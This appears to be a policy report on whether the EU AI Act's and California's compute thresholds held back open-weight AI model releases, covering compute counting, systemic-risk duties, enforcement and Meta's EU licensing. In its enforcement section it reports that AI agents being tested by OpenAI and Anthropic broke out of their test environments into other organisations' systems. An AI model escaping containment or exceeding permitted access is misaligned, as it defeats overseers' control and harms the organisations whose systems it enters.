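# Did compute-triggered AI rules hold back open-weight model releases? The evidence from the EU and California

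## What the compute-triggered rules require of open-weight models

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers a developer adjusts during training, anyone may download and use, though the licence may impose other restrictions. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. Meta's Llama series, many models from the French company Mistral and those of Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are open-weight. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access instead.

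A compute-triggered rule attaches legal duties to a model once its developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train it. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, which sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. California's legislators set theirs at 10^26. Critics predicted that such rules would stop developers from publishing weights. That prediction is hard to judge without the details of the rules, because the AI Act imposes fewer duties on freely licensed open models than on closed ones below its threshold, and the same duties on both above it.

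### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). For a language model the usual estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a fragment of one. The six has a simple origin. When the model reads a token and predicts the next, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change costs roughly twice as much again, so the total comes to about six operations per parameter per token.

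The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the main official reading of these rules, give the formula only for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Analysts generally apply it to mixture-of-experts models using the number of active parameters, and this choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, might be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute would be 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP if only active parameters count, well under the European threshold of 10^25, but 5.4 × 10^25 if all parameters count, more than five times the threshold. A dense model trained on the same data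 would reach the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

The formula mainly counts the operations used to process training text. It omits the reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that follow the main training run, and the operations used to generate artificial training data. These used to be small. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, cites an estimate that about 20% of the total compute for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model was used after pre-training. At that ratio, a developer whose formula yields 8.5 × 10^24 operations has used about 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

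The legal count includes more than the formula does. The Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, and the European Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial data and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges the weights of existing models, the compute used to make each of them counts too. The Commission excludes compute used for evaluations and safety tests, failed experiments, publicly available artificial data, auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one, is a common way of making open-weight models, so this last exclusion is generous.

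Developers may also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For one language model in the Commission's annex, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips at half of peak speed come to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Either method is acceptable if, in the developer's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. An honest report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP is therefore compatible with a true figure slightly above the 10^25 threshold.

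Legislators chose this rough measure because regulators can have it early. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, but learns what the model can do only afterwards. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders can check the figure without seeing trade secrets, and that it tracks cost, so the duties fall on well-funded firms. They concede that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, as developers get more out of later training stages and out of extra computation when the model answers a question. They also concede that there is no standard way to measure training compute. They still consider it the best available proxy before deployment.

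### What happens at 10^25

The AI Act applies these rules to general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Commission's rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that compute level by July 2025, and another 126 that might be.

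The Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute has such capabilities unless its developer shows otherwise.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. Since developers reserve computing capacity in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the main training run begins, so the notice may arrive long before there is a model to release. In the notice, the developer reports the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the number. The procedure does not require the developer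 to wait for permission.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and does not belong to the class. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission wants evidence such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. In the Commission's view, safeguards count towards compliance but do not take a model out of the class. The duties apply until the Commission accepts the argument, and the developer must notify it again if the facts behind the acceptance change.

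The possibility of exemption matters for open-weight developers, many of whom train somewhat behind the leading closed laboratories. The European Commission judges a model against the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and expects that standard to rise. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the largest runs grow tenfold in roughly eighteen months. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP that was near the frontier in 2023 would be ordinary by 2026, and its developer would have a respectable case for exemption. The developer would still have to make that case and meet the obligations in the meantime.

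The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute and the model's reach among business users. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months. Staying below the threshold therefore makes systemic-risk duties considerably less likely but does not rule them out.

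According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), the developer of a model with systemic risks must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, test it adversarially (attack it deliberately to find weaknesses), report serious incidents to the Commission and protect the model against theft and misuse. Breaches can cost the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

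None of these requirements forbids publishing weights, but some are hard to apply once weights are public. Protecting weights against theft matters before release but does little once anyone can download them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described monitoring a model after it reaches the market as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company can watch for misuse and cut off customers when it runs a model on its own servers, but it cannot see what people do with downloaded weights on their own machines. If the Commission asks it to recall the model, it cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded. Open-weight developers must therefore do more of their risk work before release, with less chance of correcting mistakes later.

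The rules are lighter for those who adapt open models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider, with its own duties, only if the modification changes the model significantly. The European Commission's indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and its compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to reach that level at present.

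### What a free licence lifts, and what it leaves

Below the systemic-risk class, the Act places fewer duties on developers who release their models openly. A developer who releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model, does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply documentation to companies that build on the model. Such a developer, if based outside the EU, also does not have to appoint a representative there. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it trained on.

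The requirements are split this way because anyone can inspect an open model, so documentation of how it was built adds less, while published weights reveal very little about the training data or whether the developer respected authors' rights.

| Duty | Closed model, or open weights under a restrictive licence | Open weights under a free licence | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
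| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for developers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

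The Act expressly ends the exemption at the systemic-risk class, probably because openness can replace transparency paperwork but not testing whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack. Publication may also let more people attempt one. Incentives therefore change abruptly at the threshold. An open-weight developer who goes from 9 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP takes on the systemic-risk duties and loses the three exemptions at the same moment, while a closed developer making the same move only takes on the duties.

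Even below the compute threshold, many open-weight models do not get the exemption because their licences are not free as the European Commission interprets the term. A free licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for certain commercial uses or once a product passes a certain number of users. A model also fails if its developer charges for access, even if academics get it free. Collecting users' personal data as a condition of access counts as charging, unless the data are used only for the model's security.

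A model can still be exempt if its licence requires credit to the original developer or requires people to share derivatives on the same terms. The licence may also contain proportionate safety clauses against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The developer may verify who its users are if it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin, and it may sell optional support or premium versions alongside the free model. Not all open-weight models are exempt, so a developer can publish its weights openly and still have to provide the full documentation the EU requires.

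### The calendar and the first months of enforcement

The duties took effect in stages, which limits the releases they could have affected directly. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but model developers' duties, including those for systemic-risk models, began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines began. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission does not require them to retrain those models where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome.

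The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems but not its separate rules on general-purpose models. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* confirms the 2027 deadline for older general-purpose models.

So developers who held back models in 2024 or the first half of 2025 were not under a binding duty of this kind. They were either anticipating the Act or responding to something else, such as EU data protection law, which had applied for years. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until August 2026.

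The Commission used its new powers within weeks. In late August 2026 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered model safety and security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and training data, and Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 firms on the two subjects, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), but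 it would not name them or their home countries.

Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language report from October, when the Commission was still reviewing the replies. Several Chinese laboratories publish their model weights, so open-weight developers may have received the copyright letters. If they did, the letters concerned duties that apply to all general-purpose models, which start at roughly 10^23, and that a free licence does not remove. The 10^25 threshold would not have been the reason for the letters.

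The sharper exchanges concerned closed models. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in early November that the AI Office had just sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which of them affected Europe. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In December, Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson answered that it had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies. No fine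 or order to withdraw a model had become public by then.

A developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary code of July 2025. Companies that don't sign, including Meta, which refused, must demonstrate compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information from the Commission.

### The argument over moving the line

The threshold has not changed. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online version of the Act that incorporates the Omnibus changes, still gives 10^25 as of 27 July 2026. The law lets the Commission change the figure through a delegated act, which needs no new ordinary legislation, and directs it to do so when the figure no longer reflects the state of the art.

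Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold began early. In July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, arguing that 10^25 would catch too many models, including previous generations, and spread the regulator's staff too thin. But they also noted that developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, which is an argument for lowering the threshold if the aim is to catch every model with that capability.

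In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. The delay affects open-weight developers because companies well behind the frontier can now reach a threshold that only frontier laboratories crossed in 2023. The systemic-risk duties therefore cover more of the open-weight field each year without any amendment to the law.

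### Five forms of chill

In this report, a rule chills a release if it causes the developer to cancel or delay it, keep the model closed, withhold it from a region or train a smaller one. The term does not imply that the public lost by it. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, published by cash.ch, reports Virkkunen's remark that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A regulator would count a release stopped for that reason as a success.

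In the simplest case, the developer weighs the cost of evaluations and the risk of a fine and decides not to release the model anywhere. Outsiders seldom learn of such a decision unless the company announces it.

A delay is easier to see, at least when the model comes out elsewhere first. The Act imposes no waiting period, so any delay it causes must come from testing, risk assessment, or lawyers' doubts about what will satisfy the AI Office. The Commission has tried to reduce those doubts by inviting developers to talk to it informally while they are still training their models.

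A developer may instead keep the weights closed and offer the model to the public only through its own servers. Above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, releasing the weights does not reduce a developer's obligations under the Act, and a closed model is far easier to monitor and withdraw. A company might also close its weights to charge for access, which would look the same from outside.

Regional withholding means releasing a model elsewhere while denying it to users or developers in one region. The European Commission's guidelines make this legally effective for open-weight models. Uploading a model to a public repository normally places it on the EU market and makes the developer its provider, even if another company hosts the repository. But a developer is not treated as the provider if it clearly and unequivocally excludes distribution and use in the EU, for instance in the model's licence.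 If a European company then builds the model into a product anyway, the Commission treats that company as the provider, with all the duties that follow.

The last form, in which the developer keeps training below the threshold, is the hardest to detect. The developer can use fewer tokens, or a mixture-of-experts design with few active parameters. It can also distil a small model from a large one, because the large model's training does not count towards the small model's total, although the operations used to generate private training data from it do. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute encourages designs that comply with the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. Yet each of these techniques also saves money, and developers were adopting them before the Act existed. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have stayed below the threshold because of European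 law, a tight budget or a shortage of chips, and the compute figure alone is not enough to tell which.

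## The competing views on whether the rules held back open releases

People who disagree about compute-triggered rules are often answering different questions. Some ask why a model stays closed or stays out of Europe, and blame the rules, other laws or the developers' own interests. Some think nobody can know yet, because enforcement has only just begun. Others expect the rules to hold back some releases and approve of that. One person can consistently hold several of these views.

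### The case that the rules deter open release

The deterrence argument starts from the undisputed fact that developers cannot recall published weights. An open-weight developer therefore has to get everything right by the day of publication, while a closed developer can correct mistakes after release.

The duty to mitigate risks conflicts most sharply with open release. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper on a biological model, gives restricting access as a typical way to meet this duty, but developers can't restrict access to a model once they publish its weights. Technical substitutes for restricting access are weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review, judged robust watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) infeasible for open-weight models because users can remove them. A law that required model developers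 to guarantee such marks would in effect require closed weights.

The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. If its lawyers put the chance of such a fine at 1%, the expected cost is €30 million, on top of testing and legal advice. Subscription revenue from a closed model can offset that cost, but a free model brings in little or no revenue directly, and the fine is still based on everything else the company sells.

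Legal uncertainty raises the estimate further. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argued that open-weight models fit poorly with the Act's assumptions about who controls what, since many companies now combine and adapt one another's models. A developer may then struggle to tell whether an incident traces back to its own model.

The definition of open source also caused uncertainty. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper from May 2025, warned that a strict definition requiring the release of training data would disqualify Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models from the exemption and could stifle their release. The paper overstates the consequences, because losing the exemption does not trigger the systemic-risk duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also settled much of the question, since their test of a free licence does not require developers to release training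 data.

In the United States, critics put more weight on delay. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he predicted long queues of models waiting for approval and a handicap against China, which would not adopt the same constraints. His objection applies more to a licensing system than to the AI Act, which does not make developers wait for permission. Opponents of SB 1047, California's 2024 bill, had also predicted that legal duties would discourage open release.

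The EU's demands are less rigid than the deterrence argument implies. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2025 report by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, notes that the Code of Practice acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after release. The Code encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

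Deterrence also depends on the regulator's reach. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, while the weights stayed freely downloadable. It concludes that enforcement works only against developers within European jurisdiction. The Act legally covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, but a fine is harder to collect from a company with no European business. If the deterrence argument is right, the rules should most deter companies like Meta, which have large European revenues to lose.

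### An economic model of openness rules

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the release decision as a game between a generalist, which has built a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which can adapt it to a particular field. Before they move, a regulator sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for models that fall short of it.

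The generalist and specialist first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from just above 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), or withholds it altogether. If it releases the model, the specialist decides how much to invest in improving it. Openness makes adaptation cheaper for the specialist, who must however pay to run the model. For the generalist, openness saves hosting costs and earns reputation but gives up revenue. Its payoff is

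payoff = (εω + δ(1 − ω))α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p

where ω is the model's openness, α₀ its initial performance and α₁ its performance after the specialist's work. The generalist's share of revenue from a closed model is δ, the reputational reward for openness is ε, and c is the cost of running the model. The generalist pays the penalty p only if ω is below the regulator's minimum, θ.

In a simplified case, initial and final performance are both 1, the generalist's revenue share is fixed at one half, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. The payoff is then 0.49 − 1.34ω, less any penalty. Without regulation, the generalist keeps the model closed and earns about 0.49. If the regulator sets the minimum openness at 0.25, complying leaves the generalist with 0.155. It stays closed and pays the penalty if that is below 0.335, and opens the model just enough to comply if the penalty is higher. If the regulator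 sets the minimum at 0.5, complying would lose the generalist 0.18. It stays closed if the penalty is below 0.49 and withdraws the model if the penalty is higher.

In the full model, the specialist's improvements and the bargaining over revenue change these figures, but the same three outcomes appear. Qiu and colleagues find that a high openness requirement with a low penalty leaves models closed and both players worse off, while a requirement and a penalty that are both too high lead the generalist to withhold the model. They also find that some moderate rules benefit both players when the initial model is weak, because the rules push the generalist to open the model, the specialist improves it, and both share the larger revenue.

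This differs somewhat from the deterrence argument, because the regulator's threshold measures openness, not compute, and the penalty falls on closed models. The game resembles the AI Act below 10^25 FLOP, where the open-source exemption gives developers a modest reason to publish. Above that line the exemption ends. In the game, a penalty on every model would not change the generalist's preferred level of openness, though it could make any release unprofitable.

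Qiu and colleagues' model produces a bias against open weights only if the same duties cost more to meet when the weights are public. The model can represent this extra cost through the term α₀ω, which covers documenting and releasing an open model, including safety risk management. This term grows with both openness and performance. If the systemic-risk duties increase it, the generalist will choose less openness. Qiu and colleagues do not estimate the size of this increase, so their work shows how deterrence could happen without showing that it did. They also leave out competition between generalists and the harm that a capable model might do to others.

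### Data protection and other older laws

On a second account, European laws other than the AI Act kept models out of Europe. Euronews (2026) reports that, depending on the product, technology companies attribute late European launches to data protection law, the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital platforms.

Those who blame data protection law point out that a developer training on people's posts, photographs or voices is handling personal data and needs a lawful basis, however little compute it uses. Photographs and recordings of identifiable people raise harder questions than most text, so multimodal models should be affected most. These problems can affect models of any size, open or closed.

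The timing also fits this account, since EU data protection law was already in force when the first disputed releases took place. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, identified data protection as the main regulatory barrier and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays.

People who think the rules deterred releases can reply that companies respond to the total legal risk of a market. New duties may be enough to stop a European launch even if an older law accounts for most of the risk. This is plausible, but it would make the compute threshold only one cause among several.

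### Commercial strategy and safety worries

Another explanation, which doesn't involve regulation, is that developers publish weights when it suits them and stop when it no longer does. Özcan and colleagues list some business reasons for publishing. A company may want to turn a capability its rivals sell into a cheap commodity, get other firms to build on its technology, or increase demand for something else it sells. Some developers also believe that public scrutiny finds safety problems that internal testing misses.

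These reasons weaken as a model improves. In Qiu and colleagues' game, the generalist tends to close its model as initial performance rises, even without regulation, because a strong model can earn subscription revenue without a specialist's help. They say this result matches the market, where Google, for example, offers weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones. Since better models have generally needed more compute, a developer could publish its small models and keep its large ones closed for commercial reasons, and outsiders could not distinguish this from avoiding the 10^25 threshold.

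Safety worries can also hold back open releases. Users can remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can weaken them by accident. In mid-2025 OpenAI postponed a planned open-weight model, citing safety concerns, after promising to test it against its own internal framework. Özcan and colleagues describe this as a voluntary effort without outside oversight. They contrast Anthropic, which warned that its closed Opus 4 model might help people make weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, which published the weights of a model that scored higher on general benchmarks. Companies with comparable technology made opposite decisions about releasing weights, which suggests that their own policies mattered a great deal.

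A company's explanation for closing a model may not settle the matter. Safety sounds better than profit as a reason, and a developer with both motives has little reason to distinguish between them in public.

### Duties too new to judge

Some observers think it is too early to judge the AI Act because the Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026. The GovAI researchers, whose data end in May 2026, warned that enforcement could create barriers later, as Figueiredo (2026) reports for the news service MLex.

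Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, looked for early reactions to the AI Act on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models. They searched more than four million repository cards, which describe what users have uploaded, along with a million discussions and 73 million records of changes. The data covered repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible. After removing irrelevant matches and records not in English, they had just over 1,500 records that mentioned the Act.

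Most statements in repository cards were about who was responsible for compliance, with little on how to comply. Some uploaders claimed the Act did not apply to them. In discussions, users reported alleged violations.

The finding is better evidence about ordinary uploaders than about the handful of companies training models near 10^25 FLOP. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that the systemic-risk duties concern only a small number of models. A model that a company decides not to publish also has no model card to search. The scarcity of mentions could therefore mean that the rule has had little effect, that few developers have noticed it, or that it has deterred a few large releases without the public knowing.

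Another possibility is that a developer that finds a duty burdensome can publish the model and ignore the duty, which may be cheaper than holding the model back as long as fines are rare. When enforcement began, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that 20 of the required summaries of training data had not appeared.

Waiting for evidence is reasonable, but some tests of the deterrence argument are already possible. Its supporters say that companies anticipate legal risk, which they can do as soon as legislators agree on a text. If the effect depends on anticipation, releases planned between 2024 and 2026 should show some sign of it. An effect that depends on seeing a competitor punished could not have begun by the end of 2026, because no fine had become public.

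### The July 2026 letter on open weights

The largest public statement in favour of open weights was an open letter from industry, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July 2026. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it in full. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and Google signed within days, followed by Amazon, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

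The signatories urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They also opposed sweeping restrictions on distillation, but accepted targeted measures against unlawful copying. They did not name any statute, bill or compute threshold as a threat. They conceded that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models and that outside researchers can find weaknesses in open models.

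Events in Washington explain the vagueness. A week earlier the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American systems. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that on 22 July a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling it from an Anthropic model, and that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Moonshot had denied distillation accusations the day before. The restrictions under discussion therefore targeted Chinese companies and their methods, regardless of how much compute a model had used.

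The letter is thus weak evidence about compute-triggered rules. Its signatories wrote to Washington about a possible American ban, so their silence on the AI Act does not show that they were content with it. Many also had money at stake. ComplexDiscovery notes that Nvidia sells hardware for running open models, while Meta and Mistral publish weights. OpenAI and Google kept their leading models closed, so signing committed them to little.

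### Restraint as the purpose of the rules

Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied that the company had ever sought a ban. He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with less capable models exempt. He also rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, arguing that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence could take years.

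On this view, a rule that stops some open releases may be working properly. If tests show that a model would substantially help someone build a biological weapon, its developer should not publish the weights, and legislators meant to prevent such releases. CEPS has doubts about enforcement but considers it sensible that the Act's open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

Özcan and colleagues would go further than equal duties and have developers release a model more openly the safer it has been shown to be. Most models could stay freely downloadable. For the riskiest, developers could limit downloads to credentialed researchers, as some biomedical databases do with sensitive data, or let researchers use a model without giving them its weights. They accept that this might one day leave most of the world without access to some models.

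Critics of restrictions mainly object that there should first be proof of marginal risk, meaning the danger that an open release adds to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. ComplexDiscovery describes a 2023 brief led by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani that found limited evidence of added danger and cautioned against blanket restrictions. The *International AI Safety Report* has since recorded a high-level consensus in favour of the concept. The dispute is now over who must produce the evidence, and when. Amodei wants developers to produce it before release, while the letter's signatories prefer protections tied to demonstrated harms.

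Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger, because a specialised model can be dangerous without reaching the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* concludes that ESM3, a biological model, falls into a gap in the Act. Conversely, a model above the threshold may be harmless by the standards of its day. Even supporters of restraint should therefore regard it as a loss if a developer abandons a safe model to avoid paperwork.

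### Where the views part

The dispute over why companies keep weights closed depends largely on whether release patterns change near the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the rules deter open release, a change should appear there, affect open models more than closed ones, and be strongest among companies with European business to lose. If business strategy is the cause, openness should decline as models improve, with no break at the threshold and no difference between Europe and elsewhere.

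If data protection law were holding back releases, it should affect image and voice models of any size. It should also cause problems in the United Kingdom, which has similar data protection law but is outside the AI Act. EU regulators could be stricter than British ones, though, so finding a model released in the UK but not in the EU would not be enough to show that the AI Act was the cause.

Judging whether restraint was good or bad requires different evidence about why a developer held back a release. A cancelled release would count as a success if tests had found a serious danger, but as a loss if the developer had found none and cancelled because it feared an unclear legal duty.

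| View | Observation that would favour it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The rules deter open release | Developers publish weights just below 10^25 FLOP and close comparable models just above it | The same developers keep publishing weights above 10^25 FLOP in the EU |
| Other laws did the deterring | Developers withhold small image or voice models in both the EU and the UK, but release large text models | Developers withhold large text models only from the EU and cite systemic-risk duties |
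| Commercial strategy or safety worries explain closed weights | Developers close their best models worldwide, including where no such rule applies | A developer that closed its weights reopens them after a legislature relaxes the duties |
| The duties are too new to judge | Release practices change after the first fines or after the August 2027 deadline for older models | Practices stay the same through several years of active enforcement |
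| Restraint is the purpose | Developers hold back models that failed tests for serious misuse and publish the rest | Developers hold back models that passed such tests, while dangerous models below the threshold appear freely |

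## Why Meta kept its image-capable Llama models out of the EU

In September 2024, and again in April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama models that could interpret images but did not license them to developers based in the European Union. Its text-only Llama models stayed available there. The compute figures, the dates and most of Meta's statements from 2024 suggest that the reason was a dispute over data protection, rather than the AI Act, which many people suspected because it had recently become law. The dispute does not explain every detail of the licence.

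### The dispute over Europeans' posts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, applies across the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the lead in supervising Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Ireland. According to the commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta told the regulator in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults in the EEA had shared on Facebook and Instagram.

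Fratta (2024) explained on Meta's behalf on 10 June, in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, that the plan covered public posts, comments, photos and captions but excluded private messages and the accounts of under-18s. Meta relied on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. This legal basis lets a company use personal data if its interests outweigh those of the people concerned, who may object. Since 22 May, Meta had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications with a link to an objection form.

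Noyb, a Vienna privacy group led by the activist Max Schrems, had complained to 11 national regulators the week before, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. It argued that Meta had no legitimate interest in the data, had described its purpose too vaguely and had discouraged people from objecting. It also complained that the processing was irreversible, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's AI Arriving in Europe*, and asked for an urgent halt. Irreversibility is a particular problem for open weights because retraining a model without someone's data does not change the copies already downloaded.

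On 14 June Meta announced that it would delay the training at the Irish regulator's request. Fratta called this "a step backwards for European innovation" and said that, without local data, Meta could offer Europeans only a second-rate version of its assistant, Meta AI. Meta would therefore not launch the assistant in Europe for the time being. The delay also gave Meta time to answer requests from the British regulator.

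The dispute lasted almost a year. In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, for a formal opinion on training and deploying AI models. The board replied in December with general criteria. Meta then revised its plans, improved its notices and objection form, and added filters for the training data and the model's output. It planned to begin training on Europeans' public content on 27 May 2025. Both releases it withheld from EU developers came before that date.

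### What Meta said, and what it released

In July 2024, before releasing a multimodal Llama model, Meta told Axios that it would release one, but "not in the EU due to the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Axios reported that Meta's problem was with the GDPR and the use of European customers' data, not the AI Act. Meta still planned to offer a larger text-only model in the EU, and to launch the multimodal model in the United Kingdom, which has nearly identical data protection law. A Meta representative said that EU regulators were taking much longer to interpret existing law than regulators elsewhere.

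However, according to heise online's *Meta*, a German news report on the same announcement, it was unclear whether Meta was worried about the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act or the GDPR. The report noted that the AI Act did not prohibit multimodal models and that its rules for general-purpose models were still a year away.

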